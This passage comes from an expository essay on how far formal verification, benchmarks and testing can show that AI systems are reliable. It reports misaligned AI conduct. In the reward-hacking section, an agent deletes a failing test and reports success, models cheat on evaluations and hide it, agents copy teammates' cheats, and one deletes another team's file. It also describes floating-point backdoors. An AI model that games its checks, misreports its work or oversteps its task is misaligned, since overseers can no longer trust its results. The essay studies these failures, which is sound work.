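The lowest value is now 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.1 and the highest is 1.1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.9, so the score is always positive. Both methods are forms of bound propagation, in which a tool carries bounds forward or backward through a network's layers.

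Keeping the formulas was easy here because both neurons were always on. Now suppose *y* can be as low as −1. Then *x* + *y* − 1 ranges from −1.1 to 0.7, so the second neuron can be on or off. *h2* no longer has a single formula, so the tool uses a straight line that is never below *h2*, rising from 0 at one end of the range to 0.7 at the other. When *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.6, the true value of *h2* is 0.5, but the line gives about 0.62. The lower bound on the score is therefore 0.6 − 0.62 = −0.02, and the proof fails again.

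A method called branch and bound avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. If the second neuron is off, the score is 2(*x* − *y*), which is at least 0.6. If it is on, the score is *x* − 3*y* + 1, which is at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. In a large network, thousands of neurons might be either on or off, and each split can double the number of cases. Tools therefore try to choose splits that tighten the bounds a lot, but they still often run out of time.

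### What the competitions show

The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Eight teams submitted tools, one withdrew, and the organisers ranked the other seven. The 25 sets of problems covered networks ranging in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Parameters are the numbers, mostly weights, that a network learns in training. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, scored nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for each wrong answer.

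The main track had 2,699 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved all but 124. Those 124 were all about image classifiers, and 71 of them came from the 200 problems in the CIFAR-100 set. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, though some of these had originally taken days.

Network size was a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about the network with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved only 125 of the 200 problems about two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design but only around 70,000 parameters each. A company cannot use these success rates to estimate its chance of verifying its own network, because the people who proposed the problems had removed many of the easy ones.

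Some of the "proofs" were also false. In one set of 50 problems, all of which had hidden counterexamples, the tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 problems respectively. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems had both a "proof" and a counterexample. This may be because NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

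Under the main scoring rule, all three tools earned points for these answers, and NNV came first on CIFAR-100. The organisers had found that the same counterexample could work on one type of hardware and fail on another. They also calculated an alternative score, which allowed for a rounding difference of one millionth when checking a counterexample and penalised the false proofs.

The 2026 competition had 13 entrants and used a new method for checking counterexamples. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On CIFAR-100 it solved 160 of 200 problems, up from 129. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no recorded errors. Two researchers had built it in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code.

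The competition does not yet require tools to supply a certificate with each proof, although Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal. Without a certificate, anyone relying on a proof has to trust the tool that produced it, and the 2025 results are a good reason to run more than one tool first.

### Ideal arithmetic and real computers

Most of these tools prove things about a network that calculates with perfect precision, but real computers round their results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In single precision, a common number format, a computer calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 as 0 because it cannot store 2^24 + 1 exactly. Double precision keeps more digits and gives 1. But even in double precision, the order of the steps can change the result, so 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors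 do many additions in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time, so a network's output can vary slightly between runs.

A verification tool can correctly bound a network's ideal output and still fail to bound the deployed network's output, because the deployed network rounds its calculations. Running the tool with perfect precision would not remove that rounding. Szász and colleagues showed this by building networks with hidden backdoors. These networks use features such as numerical precision or the order of additions to detect where they are running, and they behave differently in a chosen environment, for example by swapping their answers. All the tools the researchers tested were vulnerable to the attack.

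An attacker has to build such a network deliberately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much rounding matters for ordinary networks, using a certifier that bounds how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The certifier is formally verified, but it assumes that the network calculates exactly. In three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes at most about one hundred-thousandth the size of those of practical interest. A search starting from the test images found none at the usual sizes.

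Murray then acted as an attacker. In a network that reads handwritten digits, he added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the next layer to subtract the effect. With exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. On a real computer, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, he found a nearby image that the network classified differently, so those certificates were false. The same method produced 204 false certificates in a network that classifies clothing and 370 in one that classifies small colour photographs.

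Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the output and certifying an image only if its margin also covers that movement. His certifier rejected every certificate he had shown to be false and took only milliseconds per image. It works for a fairly simple kind of network. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program itself is unverified. A bank that trains its own fraud detector probably has little to fear from rounding, but one that gets the weights from a supplier it does not fully trust should ask for this kind of check.

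### Bounding a language model's responses

Language models are much larger than the networks in the competition, and their output is random. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one according to those probabilities. Almost any response is possible, including a harmful one, so it makes more sense to ask how likely a harmful response is than whether one is possible.

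The usual way to estimate the probability that a model's response will be acceptable is to sample some responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead calculates definite upper and lower bounds on this probability, for one prompt at a time. The method needs an oracle that marks each complete response as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, if the prompt asks for code that stores passwords, the oracle could be a program that looks for known security flaws.

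BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. Running the model once gives the probability of every possible first token. Running it again with one of those tokens added to the input gives the probability of every possible second token, and so on. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. For example, if the first token has a probability of 0.8 and the second has a probability of 0.5 after it, the probability that the response starts with those two tokens is 0.4.

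At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable branch that it has not yet resolved. If the response on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model to extend it. If the response is complete, the oracle marks it as acceptable or unacceptable. The total probability is therefore split among acceptable, unacceptable and unresolved branches.

Suppose that after many steps, 0.90 of the probability is in acceptable responses, 0.04 is in unacceptable ones and 0.06 is unresolved. The true probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.90, if all the unresolved responses are unacceptable, and 0.96, if they are all acceptable. Further steps can only narrow this range. A company that requires at least 0.99 can already reject the model for this prompt, but one that requires 0.95 has to run more steps.

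A strict requirement makes it much easier to show that a prompt is risky than that it is safe. If the company requires 0.99, BEAVER can show that the prompt fails by finding unacceptable responses with a total probability of more than 0.01. To show that the prompt passes, it has to find acceptable responses with a total probability of at least 0.99. That may be feasible for short answers, but for long answers the probability is usually spread across a vast number of wordings.

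Wadhwa and colleagues' main results are about risky prompts. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, while running the model fewer times. They also applied it to random samples of adversarial prompts, which wrap a request in instructions meant to cause bad behaviour. For every model and task, at least 42% of such prompts were risky, with 95% confidence. That figure is a statistical estimate about a population of prompts, unlike the bounds for individual prompts.

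The bounds depend on the oracle's accuracy. If the security program misses a flaw, BEAVER counts the flawed code as acceptable, and the lower bound may be too high. The oracle can be another language model, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same response. The bounds also apply only to the exact prompt, so a company would have to repeat the calculation if a user changed a word or if the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). The calculation also assumes that the software samples from the model's original probabilities, which many products adjust.

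### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want to prove things about a network's effects as well as its output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

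For a car's automatic braking system, the specification could require the car to keep a minimum distance from anything in front of it. This removes the need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But the world model has to describe how people and other vehicles move, how the brakes work on a wet road and what the camera fails to detect. If the model lets other vehicles move in any way, a crash is always possible and the verifier cannot prove the car safe. If it excludes some movements, the proof no longer applies when a driver makes one of them.

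Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the most serious risks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is always about a model, not the world. He thinks living things and other complex systems are too hard to model and measure in enough detail for strong guarantees. Social harms are arguably even harder to model because, unlike the distance between a car and a cyclist, manipulation by a chatbot has no agreed measure.

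Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can include ranges and probabilities for whatever is uncertain, and engineers can limit the AI system to a setting they understand well. They can also monitor the model's assumptions during use and switch to a simpler, safer controller if one fails. This reply seems convincing for something like a warehouse robot, where the main harms are physical and sensors can measure most of what matters, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot. Monitoring also cannot reveal the failure of an assumption that nobody thought to measure.

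Supporters also expect AI to help write the models and specifications. AI has already made proofs much easier to produce, but the evidence on specifications is less encouraging. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write specifications for 164 short programming exercises. A specification succeeded if it was proved to accept every correct example and was not proved to accept any incorrect one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the exercises, and the worst on 1%.

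These scores probably understate how well the models write specifications, because a good specification was also counted as a failure if the model could not complete the proofs. When experts wrote the specifications, the best model completed all the proofs for the correct examples in only 30% of cases. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. However, the exercises were small and had a clear right answer, unlike the task of specifying what a car or a chatbot should do.

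Specifications for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, have a similar problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the main bottleneck. When language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the original meaning. The review found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task.

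The most mature alternative is to monitor an agent as it works and block actions that break a rule. But a task can still go wrong even if every permitted action obeys the rules. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

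## What passing a test suite shows

Developers who cannot write a full specification for an AI system can still collect examples of the work it should do and test it on them. Researchers call a test suite for comparing AI models a benchmark. SWE-bench, from 2023, is one of the best-known benchmarks for models that write code.

### One task from issue to verdict

Each SWE-bench task starts with an issue, a bug report or request filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before anyone resolved the issue. The model then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

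One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find a number *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses an answer when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find 0, because 0^5 and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. A model could fix this by adding a check that returns 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*.

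The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. They come from the pull request, the changes in which a human programmer originally fixed the bug. Other tests passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything they check. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

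The SymPy patch would fail because the tests cover three issues and the model's instructions include only one. The human programmer had dealt with all three in one pull request, which also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fixed the bug in the instructions but failed the tests for the other two issues.

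### Correct work that fails

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude tasks like this. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the new version kept only 500, including the SymPy task. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

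It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the code that the instructions did not mention. For example, one issue asked for a change that would let a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so any working patch that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features, as in the SymPy case. The other seven faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

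The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, which are the most likely to have overly strict tests. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* after inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. OpenAI's figure is probably better, because OpenAI looked at more tasks and had more people review each one.

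A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best models already scored close to that, but some of them also passed tasks that should have been almost impossible.

### Answers seen in training

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions do not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the suggestion that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. This is correct, and the information is in Django's public release notes.

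This is a sign of contamination, meaning that test material was in the model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects, issues and fixes are all public. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix from a fragment of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

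GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have given some away. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, partly because they knew about requirements missing from the instructions. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

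An agent can also find an answer during the test, for example if it can access the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and has found a case in SWE-bench Verified. Removing the benchmark from the training data would not prevent it.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of real projects, but they are longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

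An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement, marking 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of it.

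The filter covered every task, so these percentages describe the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

They also make the top score of 80.3% look strange. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the top model must have passed some broken tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or learned them in training, although OpenAI found much less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified. Or the tests may have checked too little.

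In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleaner tasks. The second score seems especially useful to a company choosing between models, because it would show whether the ranking changes without the broken tasks.

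### Incomplete work that passes

Tests that check too little are harder to notice than tests that check too much, because people tend to investigate failures and accept passes. The SWE-bench Verified audit was unlikely to find such tests, since it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%.

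SWE-bench Verified also runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request changed, not each project's full test suite. Brand and Denain cite research in which some AI-written patches passed those tests but failed others in the same project. A project's full suite can miss new bugs too.

Reviews by a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, can show how much the tests miss. In a March 2026 study, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They did not know which patches came from AI. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it (add it to the project) or request changes.

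The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection does not always mean a patch is bad. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the tasks, for instance, would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores from the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

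Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to a maintainer but may not affect users. Human programmers normally revise their work after a review, but the agents had no chance to, so the study does not show that they were incapable of writing an acceptable patch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

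The study also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a correct patch for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails faulty tests can also be wrong. But the 27 issues were not a random sample, so the result is weak evidence about how often the tests reject correct patches.

Some newer benchmarks try to score patches by a maintainer's standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades them on criteria based on what open-source maintainers would merge, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The best model at its release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells its own coding agent and deliberately made the tasks hard, so stricter grading does not account for all of the gap between this score and the 80% scores on older benchmarks.

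### Code coverage

Programmers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, which is usually the percentage of a program's lines that run during the tests. Suppose a bank charges €1 for transfers of up to €1,000 and 0.1% of the amount for larger ones. A programmer writes this function:

```
def fee(amount):
    if amount > 1000:
        return amount * 0.01
    return 1
```

The third line should multiply by 0.001. Because it doesn't, the bank charges €20 for a €2,000 transfer instead of €2. Suppose the test suite tries transfers of €500 and €2,000 and checks only that the fee is more than zero. Both tests pass and every line runs, so coverage is 100%, but the fee is still ten times too high. A test that compared the second fee with €2 would have caught the mistake with the same coverage.

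Coverage also does not detect missing code. If transfers to a customer's own savings account are supposed to be free, the function is wrong for those transfers too, but coverage does not flag the error because no line implements that rule. Even a line that gives the right answer in one test can still give a wrong one for another input.

Low coverage is still informative, because a test suite cannot catch a mistake in a line that never runs. In ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its code, the agent that writes the tests uses coverage to decide which parts of the original program to explore next, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. Each test must then pass a check that it examines the output, pass on the original program, and fail on a dummy program. The last requirement would eliminate a test that accepts anything, but a test could meet it and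 still miss a subtle error.

### Cheating on tests

A program can also pass because its author wrote it only to satisfy the tests. If the only tests for the fee function used €500 and €2,000, an AI agent that could read the tests could write a function that returns €1 for the first amount, €2 for the second and nonsense for everything else. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, known as reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

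Hiding the tests, as SWE-bench does, prevents this trick. But an agent with access to the test files can remove a test that fails. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent deleted a test it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests. Zhang and her colleagues looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them.

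A model that cheats on a test may appear to have a skill it lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's tests of hacking skills cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

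Whether a model was trying to deceive anyone does not affect the accuracy of its score. NIST (2025) points out that a test gives a misleading result whenever a model solves it in a way the evaluator did not intend, even if the instructions did not forbid it. Unintended solutions also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that does the work properly can score lower than one that takes a shortcut.

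In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was at 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

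Small differences between these rates mean little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The tracker counts more than cheating on software tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates are therefore useful to a company that wants to give an agent everyday work, but they do not show what share of a model's benchmark passes are fake.

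How often agents cheat can also change a lot with the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A company that runs many agents together therefore cannot assume that each one will cheat as rarely as it does alone.

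Cheating is difficult to detect because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks and automatically records whether an agent uses them. This gives a reliable count for those shortcuts, but an agent could presumably still cheat in other ways. A company can also reduce the opportunities to cheat by keeping some tests secret and preventing the agent from editing the rest. Philipp took a similar precaution with proofs after his agents had tried to weaken the checks on their own work.

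### What test suites do well

Test suites are very good at catching faults that people already know about. When the bank discovers the mistake in its fee function, it can add a test that checks that a €2,000 transfer costs €2. The test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code, so the bank knows that the test detects this mistake. The bank can then run the test on every new version of the software, and if someone reintroduces the mistake, the test will fail before any customer pays the wrong fee.

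Testing works even when nobody can write a full specification, and no matter who wrote the code. Tests against published answers exposed the faulty encoder in Philipp's encryption software after every proof had passed. Over the years, a project's test suite becomes a record of the mistakes its programmers have found and the behaviour its users rely on. SWE-bench reuses tests from such suites. OpenAI partly blames this reuse for the faulty tasks, because a test written for one particular change may reject other correct solutions.

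A test suite can also show that a capability exists. If an agent fixes a difficult bug without having seen the answer or used a loophole, it can fix at least that bug. Many such successes support a broader conclusion. Brand and Denain argue that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. The conclusion can't be much broader, because experienced engineers could do around 90% of the tasks in under an hour and nearly half come from Django. Contamination also weakens the evidence, so evaluators should check the results on private code too.

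Failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one. The result depends partly on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit code and run commands. GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, rose from 23% to 33.2% with a different scaffold. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous skill therefore has to try hard to elicit the model's best performance.

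A test suite is often more useful for deciding against deploying a system than for approving it. If a payment agent sends money to the wrong account in a realistic test, the bank knows this can happen and has a good reason to keep the agent away from real accounts. If the agent makes no such mistake, what the bank can conclude depends on how many cases the bank tested and how closely they resemble its real payments.

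## How much a clean test record can prove

Suppose a bank tests its payment agent on 10,000 payments picked at random from the kinds its customers make, and the agent handles every one correctly. The agent could still have a fault that none of those payments triggered.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets any one payment wrong. The chance that it gets *n* payments right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 10,000 would happen about once in 22,000 attempts, so the bank can dismiss that possibility. If *p* were 1 in 100,000, a clean run would happen 90% of the time, so the bank can't dismiss it. The usual cut-off is 5%:

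(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 3 payments in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show it. For a service with 100 million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests.

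A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. A bank that saw one error in its 10,000 tests and left the agent unchanged would need roughly 5,800 more clean tests to bring the limit back to 3 in 10,000.

### Rare disasters

Ten thousand tests may be enough if a mistake costs a few euros and the bank can reverse it, but far more are needed if a failure could crash an aircraft. Civil aviation often asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a system meets this standard, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years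 for 10,000 copies running day and night.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure. They then looked for ways to shorten the testing. Running tests faster than real time helps with a system that rarely receives an input, but flight controls receive ten or more a second. They also assumed that nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies. A company can now shorten the wait by simulating thousands of copies at once, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

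Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are unrelated, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails rarely enough. A bank that uses three language models to check each payment has the same problem, since the models were probably trained on much of the same text.

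Cars need less testing, but the amount is still discouraging. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers on that measure. Driverless taxis have since driven many more miles, but that evidence came after the decision to release them.

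### Evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out what someone should believe after a clean test. The method starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For someone who starts with no view of the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t*₀ clean hours will run another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000.

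Engineers usually know how they built the software and how similar products have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini accept that, in principle, this knowledge reduces the testing needed, but it may have to contribute far more than the testing does. With one simple choice of starting belief, their formula makes the median time to failure after a clean test equal to the median the engineers assumed beforehand plus the hours of testing. If they need a median of a million hours and test for 1,000, they must have assumed a median of 999,000 hours before the test began.

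A good record on past projects doesn't justify a belief that strong. If a company has used the same method on ten projects and all succeeded, the corresponding formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Even that figure assumes the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

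Earlier evidence can help a lot when a simple safeguard checks the output of a complicated system. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment at most 3 times in 10,000, and a small separate program blocks any payment that doesn't match an approved invoice. Suppose a proof and a careful review make the bank 99.9% sure that the program has no faults. A mismatched payment can go out only if the agent makes a mistake and the program is faulty, so the chance is at most about 3 in 10 million. Testing alone would need ten million payments without a mismatch to show that.

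The bank can multiply the two numbers because the choice of next payment doesn't affect whether the safeguard has a fault. But it needs good grounds for the 99.9%, and its doubts about the two programs must be unrelated. If the bank has misunderstood an invoice format, for instance, both its tests and its safeguard could be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini report that Britain's nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms.

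### Tests drawn from real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent random samples of real use, that the system stays the same, and that the oracle catches every failure. Any of these assumptions can be false in practice.

Suppose 1% of the bank's real payments go abroad but all its test payments are domestic. The agent could get every foreign payment wrong and still have a clean record. Its real failure rate would be at least 1%, over thirty times the limit the bank calculated. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point about benchmarks. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may not do as well on real tasks, which don't come from the set.

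OpenAI has tried to fix this by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

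The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mostly from differences between the test software and the live product, and much less from a change in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, but they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

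Even a perfectly realistic sample can miss rare failures if it is too small. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A more capable model may also attract new uses that don't appear in old conversations.

### Related tests and repeated questions

Suppose the bank creates its 10,000 tests by wording each of 100 payment requests in 100 different ways. If the wording makes no difference to the agent, the bank has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3 failures in 100.

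A language model's answer often depends on the wording of the question and on chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each question, choosing the most probable token at every step, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

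Another model also reworded the questions, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

Ten thousand clean answers to one question are evidence about that exact question and little else. Testing one answer to each of 10,000 real questions gives better evidence about the overall failure rate, provided the test draws answers at random in the same way as the live product.

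### Updates and fixes

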